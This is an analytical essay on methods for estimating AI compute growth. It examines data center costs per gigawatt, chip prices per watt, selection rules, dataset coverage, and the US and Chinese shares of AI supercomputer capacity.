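Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports two other estimates, about $35 billion per gigawatt from the research firm Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from NVIDIA. Bernstein estimated that each rack of 72 NVIDIA processors costs $5.9 million, including its share of the site. At Epoch AI's ratio of IT power to chip power, such a rack needs about 150 kilowatts, which gives $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Bernstein's $35 billion figure is probably lower because its gigawatt includes some of the power used for cooling.

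Bernstein suggested that NVIDIA was looking ahead to future chips that will cost more. If so, $38 billion per gigawatt will become too low for new sites, and the method will understate growth in spending.

### Why the cost trend copies the power trend

With a fixed cost per gigawatt, a site's cost is always proportional to its power. In logarithms, with cost in billions of dollars:

log₁₀(cost) = log₁₀(38) + log₁₀(IT power)

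The first term on the right is constant, so cost and power must have the same slope. For example, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projected in August 2026 that the site's power would rise from 946 to 1,531 megawatts by early 2027 and its cost from $35.8 billion to $58.0 billion, both increases of 62 percent.

If the power of the largest site doubles every ten months, its estimated cost will too. Plotting the cost separately adds no information about spending and can't show whether companies are paying more or less per watt.

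When Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the computing capacity at Huawei's Wuhu site but left its power estimate unchanged, the estimated cost stayed at about $7.5 billion.

### Is the cost per watt really flat?

Epoch AI justifies using one value for all dates by noting that the price of AI chips per watt has been almost flat. Its January 2026 table of chip sales makes it possible to check this:

| Chip | Price | Rated power | Price per watt |
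|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | $12,000 | 400 W | $30 |
| NVIDIA H100 | $25,000 | 700 W | $36 |
| NVIDIA B200 | $37,000 | 1,200 W | $31 |
| NVIDIA B300 | $43,000 | 1,400 W | $31 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 750 W | $17 |
| Google TPU v4 | $3,389 | 340 W | $10 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,059 | 380 W | $11 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,737 | 960 W | $12 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 500 W | $8 |

NVIDIA's price per watt has changed little from the A100 to the B300, and Google's has been fairly steady. But an NVIDIA chip costs about three times as much per watt as a TPU and nearly four times as much as a Trainium2. Assuming the same price per watt at every site is therefore much harder to justify than assuming that it stays constant over time.

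Meta's site in Aiken has 129 megawatts of IT power and about 58,300 B300s, according to Epoch AI. The method gives an estimate of $3.4 billion for its computing equipment. The chips would cost $2.5 billion at the price in the table. The remaining $0.9 billion is a plausible amount for the rest of the servers and the network.

Amazon's New Carlisle site had 910 megawatts of power before an expansion in October 2026, so the method gives an estimate of $23.7 billion for its computing equipment. Its computing capacity at that point was equivalent to about a million Trainium2 chips, which would cost about $4 billion at $4,000 each. For the estimate to be right, servers and networking would have to cost nearly $20 billion, almost five times as much as the chips, so the database very likely overstates what Amazon spent.

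This could also rank the sites in the wrong order. In early November 2026, the database listed New Carlisle at $39.3 billion and Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion because New Carlisle had more power, but Colossus 2 was probably more expensive. Colossus 2 has NVIDIA chips, and its computing capacity was equal to roughly 440,000 B200s, which would cost about $16 billion before servers and networking.

Part of the gap exists because the prices measure different things. Epoch AI uses the market price for NVIDIA's chips, which includes NVIDIA's profit, but uses Google's and Amazon's procurement costs for their own chips. These costs are lower than the price an outside customer would pay. According to Epoch AI, Google's chips, called TPUs, were due to go on sale to companies such as Anthropic in 2026, and future estimates will use the average price across all customers. The estimated price of a TPU could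 then jump even if Google's own costs stayed the same.

A fixed cost per watt can bias estimates of spending growth if the mix of chips changes. If chips designed by Google and Amazon fill a growing share of the largest sites, the average cost per watt will fall, and the fixed value will overstate growth. A shift toward NVIDIA chips would make it understate growth.

The 2025 study offers another possible check, since it estimated cost and power separately. Cost grew 1.9× a year and power 2.0×, which implies that hardware cost per watt fell by about 5 percent a year. Given the uncertainty in both trends, cost per watt may not have changed at all. But the two estimates aren't fully independent, because both are usually calculated from the same chip count.

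### Inflation

A dollar in 2019 bought more than a dollar in 2025, so researchers usually convert old costs into the dollars of a single year. Pilz and colleagues use January 2025 dollars:

adjusted cost = original cost × price index in January 2025 / price index at the original date

If the price index rose from 100 to 115, a cluster that cost $100 million at the earlier date would count as $115 million. This adjustment raises the older costs, so it lowers the growth rate. With inflation of 3 percent a year, growth of 1.96× a year before adjustment becomes 1.90×.

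The choice of price index can make a small difference. Pilz and colleagues use the US producer price index for data processing and hosting, which tracks what companies charge for those services. Epoch AI's study of chip prices uses the consumer price index, which tracks what households pay. Neither index adjusts for newer chips being faster, so the results show growth in spending rather than in what the money buys.

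The database's method does not adjust separately for inflation. It applies the same $38 billion to sites of every date, so it values an older site at roughly today's cost, regardless of what the owner paid at the time.

### Why the two cost series don't join

The study put the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives $12.9 billion for the same site in June 2026. Plotting both figures on one line would suggest that the cost rose by 84 percent.

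Most of that increase comes from including construction, which the study leaves out. At $12 billion per gigawatt, construction for the site's 340 megawatts comes to about $4.1 billion. The remaining $8.8 billion for computing equipment is only 26 percent more than the study's figure, and by 2026 the site also had more chips.

The two methods agree well on Colossus as of March 2025. The study's assumptions imply 284 megawatts of IT power, which at $26 billion per gigawatt comes to $7.4 billion. The later documentation lowers the allowance for other equipment, which reduces the power to 255 megawatts and the cost to $6.6 billion. The study's figure of $7 billion is between these two results. But Colossus used NVIDIA chips, for which the cost-per-watt method works best, so this agreement is little evidence that the method works for sites with TPUs or Trainium.

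Joining the full figures would distort the growth rate, because adding construction multiplies the cost by 38/26, or 1.46. Suppose a sample is spread evenly over six years and its last third uses the new definition. A true growth factor of 1.9 per year would then appear to be about 2.1. A researcher who wants a longer series should use only the computing equipment from the database, price it by chip type where possible, and convert everything into the same year's dollars. She would also need to estimate the cost of some clusters with both methods, including clusters with Google's and Amazon's chips, to see whether the results differ consistently.

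## How much does the growth estimate depend on the selection rule?

Published growth rates for computing performance range from 1.45× a year for the leading machine on the TOP500 list to 3.3× for the largest AI data center. Part of the difference is due to which machines researchers count. The rest comes from the years they cover and the units they use.

Some estimates cover all the world's AI chips instead of the largest clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes earlier work by Epoch AI, reports that the total stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3× a year since 2022.

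| What grew | Machines counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | Top ten clusters | 2019–March 2025 | 2.54× | 2.35–2.74 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Highest performance at 32, 16 or 8 bits | Top ten by that measure | 2019–March 2025 | 2.55× | 2.34–2.78 | Pilz and colleagues |
| 16-bit performance | Record holders, first to last | June 2019–March 2025 | 2.0× | – | Calculated from Pilz and colleagues |
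| 16-bit performance | Leading company clusters | 2019–March 2025 | 2.69× | 2.47–2.92 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Highest performance | Leading company clusters | 2019–March 2025 | 3.00× | 2.76–3.27 | Pilz and colleagues |
| 8-bit performance | Leading company clusters | July 2021–March 2025 | 3.17× | 2.78–3.61 | Pilz and colleagues |
| 16-bit performance | Leading public clusters | 2019–March 2025 | 1.9× | 1.6–2.2 | Pilz and colleagues |
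| Number of chips | Top ten at 16 bits | 2019–March 2025 | 1.60× | 1.45–1.78 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Number of chips | Top ten by highest performance | 2019–March 2025 | 1.46× | 1.29–1.64 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | Top ten at 16 bits | 2019–March 2025 | 1.92× | 1.76–2.11 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | Top ten by highest performance | 2019–March 2025 | 1.76× | 1.58–1.97 | Pilz and colleagues |
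| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | Leading company clusters, 16 bits | 2019–March 2025 | 2.06× | 1.88–2.26 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Total power, including cooling | Top ten at 16 bits | 2019–March 2025 | 1.95× | 1.77–2.15 | Pilz and colleagues |
| 8-bit performance | Largest single site | August 2024–May 2026 | 3.3× | 2.3–5.1 (simulated) | Epoch AI |
| IT power | Largest single site | Since mid-2024 | 2.3× | – | Epoch AI |
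| Computing capacity | All AI chips | Since 2022 | 3.3× | 2.7–4.1 | *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* |
| Computing capacity | Chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | – | Epoch AI |
| 64-bit performance | Top TOP500 machine | 1994–2023 | 1.45× | – | Benhari et al., cited by Pilz and colleagues |

### Ranking by a different precision

Pilz and colleagues repeated their analysis with clusters ranked by their highest performance at 32, 16 or 8 bits. Estimated growth in performance barely changed, but estimated growth in hardware cost fell from 1.92× to 1.76× a year, which lengthens the doubling time from 13 months to 15. Over six years, costs would grow 30-fold instead of 50-fold.

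The cost trend probably changed because newer chips benefit from the 8-bit measure and many older ones don't. Suppose the tenth-largest cluster has 10,000 V100s, which can perform 1.25×10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16 bits and are no faster at 8. Matching it takes about 1,260 H100s if the ranking uses 16-bit performance, but 630 if it uses each chip's highest performance. At $35,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the smallest new cluster to reach the top ten would cost $44 million in the 16-bit ranking and $22 million in the other. Both rankings would list the new cluster at 1.25×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, because each uses its own measure of performance.

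Ranking by highest performance therefore lets smaller and cheaper clusters into the later part of the sample. This lowers growth in cost and in the number of chips, while measured performance per chip rises faster:

performance growth = growth in number of chips × growth in performance per chip

The two growth factors multiply to 2.56 at 16 bits (1.60 × 1.60) and 2.58 by highest performance (1.46 × 1.77). Both products are slightly above the directly fitted rates of 2.54 and 2.55, probably because of rounding and because some clusters lack a chip count. Growth in power also fell, from 1.95× to 1.78×.

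The two samples almost certainly share most of their clusters, so the difference between the two cost estimates comes from the few that entered or left the top ten. The overlap between the estimates' confidence intervals therefore doesn't mean the difference is random.

The change of measure affected the leading company clusters differently. Their annual growth barely changed for chips (from 1.82× to 1.83×) and cost (from 2.06× to 2.05×), but rose from 2.69× to 3.00× for performance. The new performance growth rate is 1.115 times the old one, a difference that compounds to a factor of 1.96 over the study period. This is close to the factor of two that chips gain at 8 bits, so almost all of the faster growth comes from the change of unit.

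The top ten as a whole probably changed more, because government machines like Frontier fall in the ranking when the measure changes and company clusters with newer chips can take their places.

### Company and government clusters

16-bit performance grew by a factor of 2.69 a year for leading company clusters and 1.9 for leading public ones, which belong to governments and universities. Over six years, these rates multiply performance by about 380 and 47. Pilz and colleagues report a p-value of 0.022 for the difference. If the two sectors had grown at the same rate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about once in 45 times.

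The public machines started out larger and then fell behind. By March 2025, El Capitan, the most powerful public machine, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance.

Companies' computing performance grew faster mainly because they bought more chips. Their chip count rose 1.82× a year, versus 1.60× for the top ten as a whole, while their performance per chip improved more slowly, at 1.50× versus 1.60×. Their costs therefore rose 2.06× a year and their power use 2.16×, both faster than for the top ten as a whole.

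The overall figure of 2.54× is lower than the company figure because the sample's early years include many large government machines. These raise the early end of the trend line, which makes it flatter. The company trend is the better measure of what AI companies are building, because the combined trend covers the most powerful AI machines regardless of who owns them.

The study excludes clusters with both public and private owners from this comparison. It doesn't clearly explain how it chose the leading clusters in each sector. Its methods section says that every regression uses the 57 clusters in the worldwide top ten, which suggests that the study divided those 57 by owner. If so, the public trend covers only government clusters large enough for that top ten, and smaller ones may have grown at a different rate.

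### Starting before 2019

Pilz and colleagues left the unusually large clusters from 2017 and 2018 out of their fit. Including them would raise the early end of the line and lower the growth rate, but the study's data for those years are too limited to show by how much.

As a rough calculation, suppose the 57 clusters are spread evenly over the study period and lie along a line with growth of 2.54× a year. Adding ten clusters from 2017 and 2018, each with twice the performance the line predicts for its date, lowers the growth factor to about 2.4. If each has four times the predicted performance, the factor falls to about 2.2. Both results are near or below the bottom of the interval of 2.35 to 2.74, which reflects only the scatter of the clusters in the fit.

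Apart from missing data, the paper's reason for treating the older machines separately is that scientists used the leading government systems of that period for many kinds of research, while companies built many of the later ones for AI. Whether to include the older machines therefore depends partly on whether the trend is meant to describe AI development or large computers in general.

An early machine can strongly affect the growth estimate under the record rule. Summit led the study's list in June 2019 with 3,492 H100e at 16 bits, and Colossus led in March 2025 with 200,000. That is growth of 2.0× a year, compared with 2.54× for the top ten over nearly the same period. Both estimates use the same dataset and unit, so most of the difference comes from the selection rule. Summit was exceptionally large for its time, and the record trend starts from its full size, while the top-ten trend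 also includes the smaller clusters that opened soon afterwards.

The record is just as sensitive to the end date. If it ended with Meta's cluster, which led in June 2024, growth would be only 1.5× a year. The arrival of Colossus therefore raised the five-year average growth factor by 0.5 within nine months.

### The record for the largest site

In June 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of the largest single data center over time. Epoch AI mentions ten past observations in the description but lists only nine in the table, from 80,000 H100e at Google's Papillion site in August 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The discrepancy has little effect on the growth estimate, since a least-squares line through the nine also gives 3.3× a year, or a doubling every seven months.

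The growth estimate is very uncertain because it rests on nine points over less than two years. From the first record to the last, capacity grew 9.5-fold in 1.8 years, or 3.5× a year. If the real interval was three months shorter, the rate would be 4.3×, and if it was three months longer, the rate would be 3.0×. The 2025 study's list of record holders runs from June 2019 to March 2025, so shortening its interval by three months would raise the rate only from 2.0× to 2.1×.

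Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations with altered sizes and dates to measure this effect. For sites on the record list, it assumed that the true capacity is within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80 percent of the time, and the true opening date within three months. For other sites, which it had studied less closely, it used a factor of 1.5 and six months.

The resulting growth factors range from 2.3 to 5.1, which correspond to doubling times of ten to five months. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative, not a true confidence interval. It depends on the error sizes the researchers chose, and the simulations can only rearrange sites already in the database.

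The researchers think at least one record holder is probably missing, perhaps a large site outside the United States. A missing site near the start of the period would mean true growth was slower than 3.3×, and one near the end would mean it was faster.

Selecting the largest of several uncertain estimates also favors sites whose capacity the researchers have overestimated. This makes the record look too high, but it affects the growth rate only if the bias changes over time.

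Epoch AI began the analysis in August 2024 because that was when Colossus launched and the investment boom was starting to produce finished data centers. This is a reasonable choice, but other starting points give quite different results:

| First record in the fit | Number of records | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 24,576 H100e cluster, June 2024 | 10 | 4.2× |
| Google Papillion, August 2024 | 9 | 3.3× |
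| Colossus at 200,000 H100e, February 2025 | 7 | 2.8× |

The first row mixes two datasets because it adds a cluster from the 2025 study to Epoch AI's list. Moving the start by eight months still changes the growth factor by 1.4, about half the width of the simulated range. By Epoch AI's description, the simulations varied the sizes and dates of the sites but not the decision to start in August 2024, so they leave out an important source of uncertainty.

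### Why the power record grows more slowly

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3× a year, compared with 3.3× for computing capacity. Both analyses use the record rule and cover similar periods, so the difference comes mainly from the unit of measurement.

If computing capacity grows 3.3× and power 2.3×, computing capacity per watt must grow about 1.43×. This agrees well with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy efficient each year.

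The agreement partly results from the method, because Epoch AI calculates most sites' computing capacity from their power and an assumed type of chip. The chip assumptions therefore determine most of the gap between the two trends.

The two Colossus sites allow a somewhat better check, because their owner disclosed the types and numbers of chips. Colossus 1 had roughly 700 to 780 H100e per megawatt of IT power in February 2025, depending on the allowance for other equipment, and Colossus 2 had about 1,160 in August 2026. H100e per megawatt therefore grew 30 to 40 percent a year between the two sites, slightly less than the two record trends imply.

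Different sites can also hold the two records, as New Carlisle and Colossus 2 did in early November 2026. New Carlisle had only about 770 H100e per megawatt. The ratio between the records therefore depends on both which companies hold them and how quickly chips improve.

The power needed by the top ten clusters in the 2025 study grew more slowly still, at 1.95× a year. A small part of the difference from 2.3× arises because the study counts a site's total power, including cooling, while Epoch AI's record counts only IT power. The study assumes that the ratio of total power to IT power fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025 as cooling improved, so its IT power grew by about 1.98× a year. The rest of the difference comes from the selection rule, the period and errors in the estimates.

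Epoch AI repeated the power analysis in 2025 with an updated dataset. This time, 65 clusters met the top ten rule, and the researchers could estimate the power of 60 of them. They also reduced the allowance for equipment other than AI chips from 2.03 to 1.82 times the chips' power. They estimated that power grew 1.9× a year, with an interval of 1.7 to 2.1. The smaller allowance lowers most power estimates by the same proportion, so it has little effect on the growth rate, and the extra clusters evidently didn't change the rate much either.

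### How the estimates get from 2.5× to 3.3×

The 2025 study estimates growth of 2.5× a year, and the record analysis estimates 3.3×. This difference does not by itself show that growth at the frontier has accelerated, because the two estimates are based on different machines, precisions and years. The study's other results make it possible to separate some of these effects.

All the sites that have held Epoch AI's record belong to companies. Limiting the study to company clusters raises the growth estimate from 2.54× to 2.69×. Also switching to 8-bit performance and starting in July 2021 raises it to 3.17×. Pilz and colleagues started their 8-bit trend there because fewer than 50 of their clusters supported 8-bit calculation before then.

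The later start probably accounts for most of that second increase. Performance per chip improved at almost the same rate, 1.50× a year at 16 bits and 1.48× at 8 bits, but growth in the number of chips rose from 1.82× to 2.14× a year. Measuring performance at 8 bits can affect chip counts only by changing which clusters make the list, and ranking company clusters by their highest performance left growth in their chip counts almost unchanged over the full period. So companies seem to have expanded their clusters faster after mid-2021 than their average rate since 2019.

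The remaining step, from 3.17× to 3.3×, is far too small to be meaningful, since the interval for the study's figure runs from 2.78× to 3.61× and the simulated range for the record is even wider. These estimates give little reason to think that growth at the frontier sped up again after August 2024.

Hardware cost follows a similar pattern. It grew 1.92× a year for the top ten clusters since 2019, 2.06× for leading company clusters, and 2.39× (interval 2.09 to 2.73) for company clusters in the 8-bit trend since July 2021. Applying the 1.92× figure to AI companies may therefore underestimate how quickly the cost of their largest clusters has grown.

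### Growth below the record

The record says little about how fast other large sites are growing. The site estimates that Epoch AI published in June 2026 make it possible to compare the sites at different ranks on two dates 11 months apart:

| Rank by computing capacity | 30 June 2025 | 31 May 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 300,000 H100e | 760,000 H100e | 2.5× |
| 5th | 110,000 H100e | 450,000 H100e | 4.1× |
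| 10th | 62,000 H100e | 220,000 H100e | 3.5× |
| Top ten combined | 1.36 million H100e | 4.43 million H100e | 3.3× |

The sizes of the fifth-largest and tenth-largest sites grew faster than the size of the largest in this period because several companies finished very large sites within a few months of each other. A trend based on the ten largest sites would have been steeper than one based only on the largest.

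The figures depend heavily on the starting date because, according to Epoch AI, Amazon opened large parts of New Carlisle and another site in Mississippi on 23 June 2025. Starting on 20 June instead would give increases of 3.8× for the record, 5.6× for fifth place and 4.7× for tenth. The lower ranks would still grow faster, but the record's increase would be about 1.5 times as large as with the original starting date.

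Part of the faster growth at lower ranks could come from gaps in the database. Epoch AI concentrated on finding the largest sites, and some smaller ones may lack estimates for their early months. If it missed several medium-sized sites that were already running in June 2025, the fifth- and tenth-largest sites at that time were larger than the database shows, and growth at those ranks was slower.

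Between 2019 and 2025, the record grew more slowly than the top-ten trend because Summit was far ahead of the other clusters in 2019. The record would grow faster than the top-ten trend in a period that began with several similar clusters and ended with one far ahead of the rest. No fixed correction can therefore convert a record trend into a top-ten trend.

### All the world's AI chips

The total stock of AI chips grew 3.3× a year from 2022, the same rate as the record site since August 2024. The match is a coincidence, because the periods differ and the stock includes chips in thousands of smaller installations.

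The stock and quarterly sales can also grow at different rates even when they describe the same chips. Suppose a new industry sells chips worth 1 unit of computing capacity in its first year, and sales grow 2.5× a year after that:

| Year | Sold that year | Total stock | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5× |
| 3 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 2.8× |
| 4 | 15.6 | 25.4 | 2.6× |

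The stock grows faster than sales at first because it starts from almost nothing. As it builds up, its growth rate falls toward that of sales.

The real figures look similar. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes a surge in sales in 2023, followed by growth of 2.5× a year from 2024. In November 2026, it put the latest annual increase in computing capacity at 2.6×, down from the earlier 3.3×. Most of that fall is expected as the stock catches up with the slower growth in sales since 2024, so it doesn't imply that sales growth recently collapsed.

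The early growth in the stock may also look too fast because Epoch AI's estimates start in different years for different designers. Older chips are missing from the base, and a designer's entry into the data can look like growth in world capacity even if the designer had already been making chips for years.

Sales are the better guide for planning electricity supply or chip production, because they show how much new capacity is arriving. The total stock is more useful for estimating how much computing AI companies have available. Neither measures how fast the largest sites are growing, since a company can put new chips in one data center or spread them over twenty.

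### The TOP500

The 64-bit performance of the leading TOP500 machine grew 1.45× a year between 1994 and 2023, doubling about every 22 months. This growth rate is far lower than the one in Epoch AI's analysis of the largest site, even though both follow a single leading machine, so the selection rule can't explain most of the difference.

Pilz and colleagues give two other explanations. Chips have improved much faster at the low-precision calculations used in AI than at 64-bit ones. And governments, which funded most of the leading TOP500 machines, increased their budgets slowly, while companies sharply increased spending on AI hardware in the 2020s.

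The study's public clusters also belong to governments and universities, but their 16-bit performance grew 1.9× a year. Much of the gap between this and the TOP500's 1.45× is probably due to precision, although the TOP500 figure covers three decades and the public cluster trend only six years. Company clusters grew 2.69× a year, measured in the same unit over the same period as the public clusters, so the gap between those two rates reflects who built the machines.

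The estimated rate of chip improvement also depends on which chips researchers include. At 16-bit precision, AI chips in general have become 1.38× faster a year (interval 1.28 to 1.48), while performance per chip in the top ten clusters grew 1.60× a year. Pilz and colleagues think this is because the owners of leading clusters mostly buy the best chips available. Multiplying the general rate of chip improvement by the growth in cluster size would put performance growth in the top ten at only 2.2× a year, instead of the 2.54× they found.

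## Can a partial sample still give the right trend and the right shares?

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they believe its overall distribution is "broadly representative". Epoch AI's web page for the dataset says the same. Whether the dataset is representative enough depends on what it is used to estimate. The estimated growth rate will be correct if the dataset misses the same proportion of the frontier every year, even a large one, and estimated national shares will be correct if it misses the same proportion of capacity in every country.

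### How missing clusters change a growth rate

Suppose that gaps in the data make the frontier look smaller than it is, so that researchers record only a fraction c of its true size:

recorded size = c × true size

If c changes during the period, the estimated growth includes that change:

estimated growth factor = true growth factor × (c at the end / c at the start)^(1/years)

If the leading clusters actually grow 2.5× a year and c rises from one half to one over six years, the researchers will find growth of about 2.8× a year, because the doubling of c multiplies their estimate by the sixth root of 2, or about 1.12. If c falls from one to one half over the same period, they will find 2.2×. If c stays at one half, they will find the correct 2.5×, and only the level of their trend line will be wrong.

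The fraction c differs from coverage. A dataset that missed thousands of small clusters but no large ones could have 15 percent coverage and a c of one. Missing large clusters lowers c because smaller ones move up to fill their ranks. Suppose the second-largest cluster is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on, and researchers find only the even-numbered ones. Their top ten would be the clusters truly ranked 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20. Each is half the size of the cluster that should hold its rank, so c is one half.

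The formula is exact for a fitted line if c changes at a steady rate. A sudden change of the same size halfway through affects the line's slope more. With clusters spread evenly over the six years, a jump in c from one half to one at the midpoint would raise the estimate from 2.5× to about 3.0×.

In China, where Pilz and colleagues could compare their 16-bit totals with those of the market research firm IDC, coverage changed from year to year:

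| End of year | In the dataset (FLOP/s) | IDC's total (FLOP/s) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.05×10¹⁹ | 7.50×10¹⁹ | 14% |
| 2021 | 1.88×10¹⁹ | 1.55×10²⁰ | 12% |
| 2022 | 3.46×10¹⁹ | 2.60×10²⁰ | 13% |
| 2023 | 4.18×10¹⁹ | 4.17×10²⁰ | 10% |
| 2024 | 1.46×10²⁰ | 7.25×10²⁰ | 20% |

From 2020 to 2024, the Chinese total in the dataset grew 1.93× a year, which overestimates the 1.76× growth in IDC's total. The formula accounts for the difference, since coverage rose by a factor of 1.44 over those four years and the fourth root of 1.44 is 1.095. If the series had ended in 2023, the dataset would have underestimated growth instead, at 1.58× a year compared with 1.77× for IDC.

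These are national totals rather than frontier clusters, and IDC's figures are estimates too. Still, the comparison shows that coverage can change a lot within a range like "10 to 20 percent". It stayed in that range every year but doubled in the last year.

### Did researchers always find the same share of the frontier?

The best reason to think c has been stable is that the largest clusters are hard to miss. Companies like to announce them, and satellites can photograph their cooling equipment.

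That argument is much weaker for earlier years. Epoch AI expects its data center database to capture the true frontier only between 2024 and 2028, although some entries date back to 2019. The 2025 study relied on public reports for the whole period, and its authors' access to them changed in several ways.

Some of the changes would have lowered c. Secretive companies replaced governments as the owners of most leading clusters, and Chinese owners withdrew from the TOP500.

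The gap in the Google data also seems to have been large by the end of the study. In Epoch AI's June 2026 table, five of the ten largest sites operating on 1 March 2025 are Google's, with a combined capacity of about 300,000 H100e. Google's chips provide 2.3 percent of the 16-bit performance in the 2025 dataset, equal to about 25,000 H100s. Unless the later estimates are far too high, Pilz and colleagues must have missed most of the capacity at those five sites. Some of the sites might not have qualified as single clusters, but at least one probably did.

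If missing Google sites made the typical top-ten cluster appear half its true size by 2025, and nothing comparable was missing in 2019, true growth would have been about 2.85× a year instead of the recorded 2.54×. The second condition is doubtful because Google already had large TPU systems in 2019, and nobody has checked how many the dataset missed.

Other changes would have raised c. Pilz and colleagues built their initial dataset from Google Alerts for the phrase "AI supercomputer" between June 2023 and August 2024, so clusters announced in those months were more likely to be noticed. Their later web search used the same number of queries for each 12-day window, which reduces this bias, but the phrase was probably less common in 2019. Companies also had more reason to advertise their clusters once investors became excited about AI.

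The record for the largest cluster shows that c can change quickly. In June 2024, the largest cluster in the study was Meta's, with 24,576 H100e. Epoch AI now estimates that Google's Papillion site had 80,000 H100e by 11 August. If Papillion was already that large in June, the study's record was 31 percent of the true one. By March 2025, Colossus was the largest cluster on both lists, with 200,000 H100e, so c for the record was back to one.

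A record trend from June 2019 to June 2024 would have been badly affected. Growth is 1.5× a year with Meta's cluster as the endpoint and about 1.9× with Papillion. The second rate is approximate because the study's 2019 figure is at 16 bits and Papillion's is at 8 bits. A trend that ended in March 2025 would have been unaffected, because growth calculated from two endpoints depends only on the first and last values of c.

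The most specific evidence is about Google, and it suggests the study is somewhat more likely to have underestimated growth than overestimated it. The size of the error is unknown.

### Why the confidence interval does not include this error

The study's 90 percent interval for performance growth, 2.35× to 2.74×, reflects only how widely the recorded clusters scatter around the fitted line.

A steady change in c wouldn't even increase the scatter. Suppose researchers find growth of 2.54× a year in complete data, then halve the size of the earliest clusters, leave the latest unchanged, and shrink the rest by a factor that changes at a steady rate over time. On a log scale, these reductions lie on a straight line, so the points fit their new trend line exactly as well as they fitted the old one. The growth estimate rises to 2.85×, with an interval of 2.64× to 3.08×. That interval looks just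 as precise as the original but excludes the true rate of 2.54×.

Over the study's six years, c would have to change by a factor of about 1.6 to move the true growth rate from 2.54× to either end of the published interval. A change that large, such as a rise from 50 to 80 percent, is quite possible given what happened to coverage in China during 2024. A more realistic interval would account for both the scatter and plausible changes in c, and would be considerably wider.

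### Are the national shares right?

A similar formula applies to the ratio between two countries:

recorded ratio = true ratio × (coverage of the first / coverage of the second)

Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the dataset's performance in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. In some of their charts, they suggest that each country's true capacity is probably five to ten times the recorded amount, which is the inverse of 20 to 10 percent coverage. The recorded national shares match the true shares only if the researchers covered every country equally well.

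For China, the comparison with IDC gives 20 percent coverage at the end of 2024. There was no equivalent total for the United States, but the study's comparison by company provides a rough substitute. The dataset contains 17 to 21 percent of the H100s and similar chips reported for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Apple and CoreWeave combined. American coverage is probably lower once Google's TPUs are included.

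The same comparison is less reliable for Chinese coverage than the IDC comparison, which uses performance. The researchers often knew a Chinese system's performance but not its type of chip, and a comparison based on chip counts leaves out such systems. By that count, the dataset has only 8,000 of the 540,000 NVIDIA chips reported for ByteDance and Tencent, or 1.5 percent.

Recalculating the shares with different levels of coverage shows how far they could move. These examples use the study's 16-bit totals and assume 15 percent coverage of all other countries:

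| Coverage of the United States | Coverage of China | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 84% | 9% |
| 15% | 15% | 75% | 16% |
| 20% | 10% | 63% | 26% |

The United States has a clear majority in all three. With 20 percent coverage of China, the American share would fall below half only if the dataset contained more than 52 percent of American capacity, and nobody believes it contains that much. Most AI supercomputer capacity is therefore very likely in the United States, but the estimate of about 15 percent for China is much less certain.

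Changes in national shares are harder to trust. In the dataset, China's share rises from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, then falls to 15 percent. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the peak was real or a result of their low coverage.

The IDC comparison puts coverage of China at 12 percent in 2021, slightly lower than the year before, so unusually good coverage there can't explain the peak in China's share. If the peak is artificial, it must come from poor coverage elsewhere, an inaccurate IDC total or a few unusual entries. If the researchers had covered the rest of the world half as well as China, the true Chinese share would have been 25 percent. One machine, Sunway OceanLight, provides nearly a third of the Chinese performance recorded at the end of 2021. Its processors may not count as AI chips, and without it China's share would have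 been about 31 percent.

Part of the later decline could also be due to coverage, which fell from 13 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in 2023. That drop would have lowered China's recorded share even if its true share had not fallen.

Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* gives the United States 77.6 percent of 16-bit performance and China 10.8 percent, based on the 482 existing clusters in a later version of the same dataset. Because it uses the same dataset, it doesn't independently confirm the American share, but it shows that China's can change by almost a third with a different version or treatment of the data. Some of the difference may come from counting both the original and enlarged versions of expanded clusters.

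### What the shares measure

Others often leave out the sample's limits when they repeat its results. A Carnegie Endowment policy report says that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. The date and proportion match those in *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), but that study's figure is a share of performance, not of the number of clusters. A heading in the study's own summary also blurs this distinction by saying that the United States hosts 75 percent of AI supercomputers.

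Among 746 entries in the dataset, including some excluded from the study's analysis, 230 clusters are in China and 187 are in the United States. The Chinese clusters are much smaller on average, so China can lead in number of clusters while being far behind in total computing power.

A cluster's location also doesn't show who controls it, because a foreign company may own it and customers anywhere may be able to rent its chips through a cloud service.

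### The shift from governments to companies

Pilz and colleagues classify a project as mixed if it is jointly public and private, or if it is private but received more than a quarter of its funding from a government. The private share of performance rose from just under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 to 15 percent.

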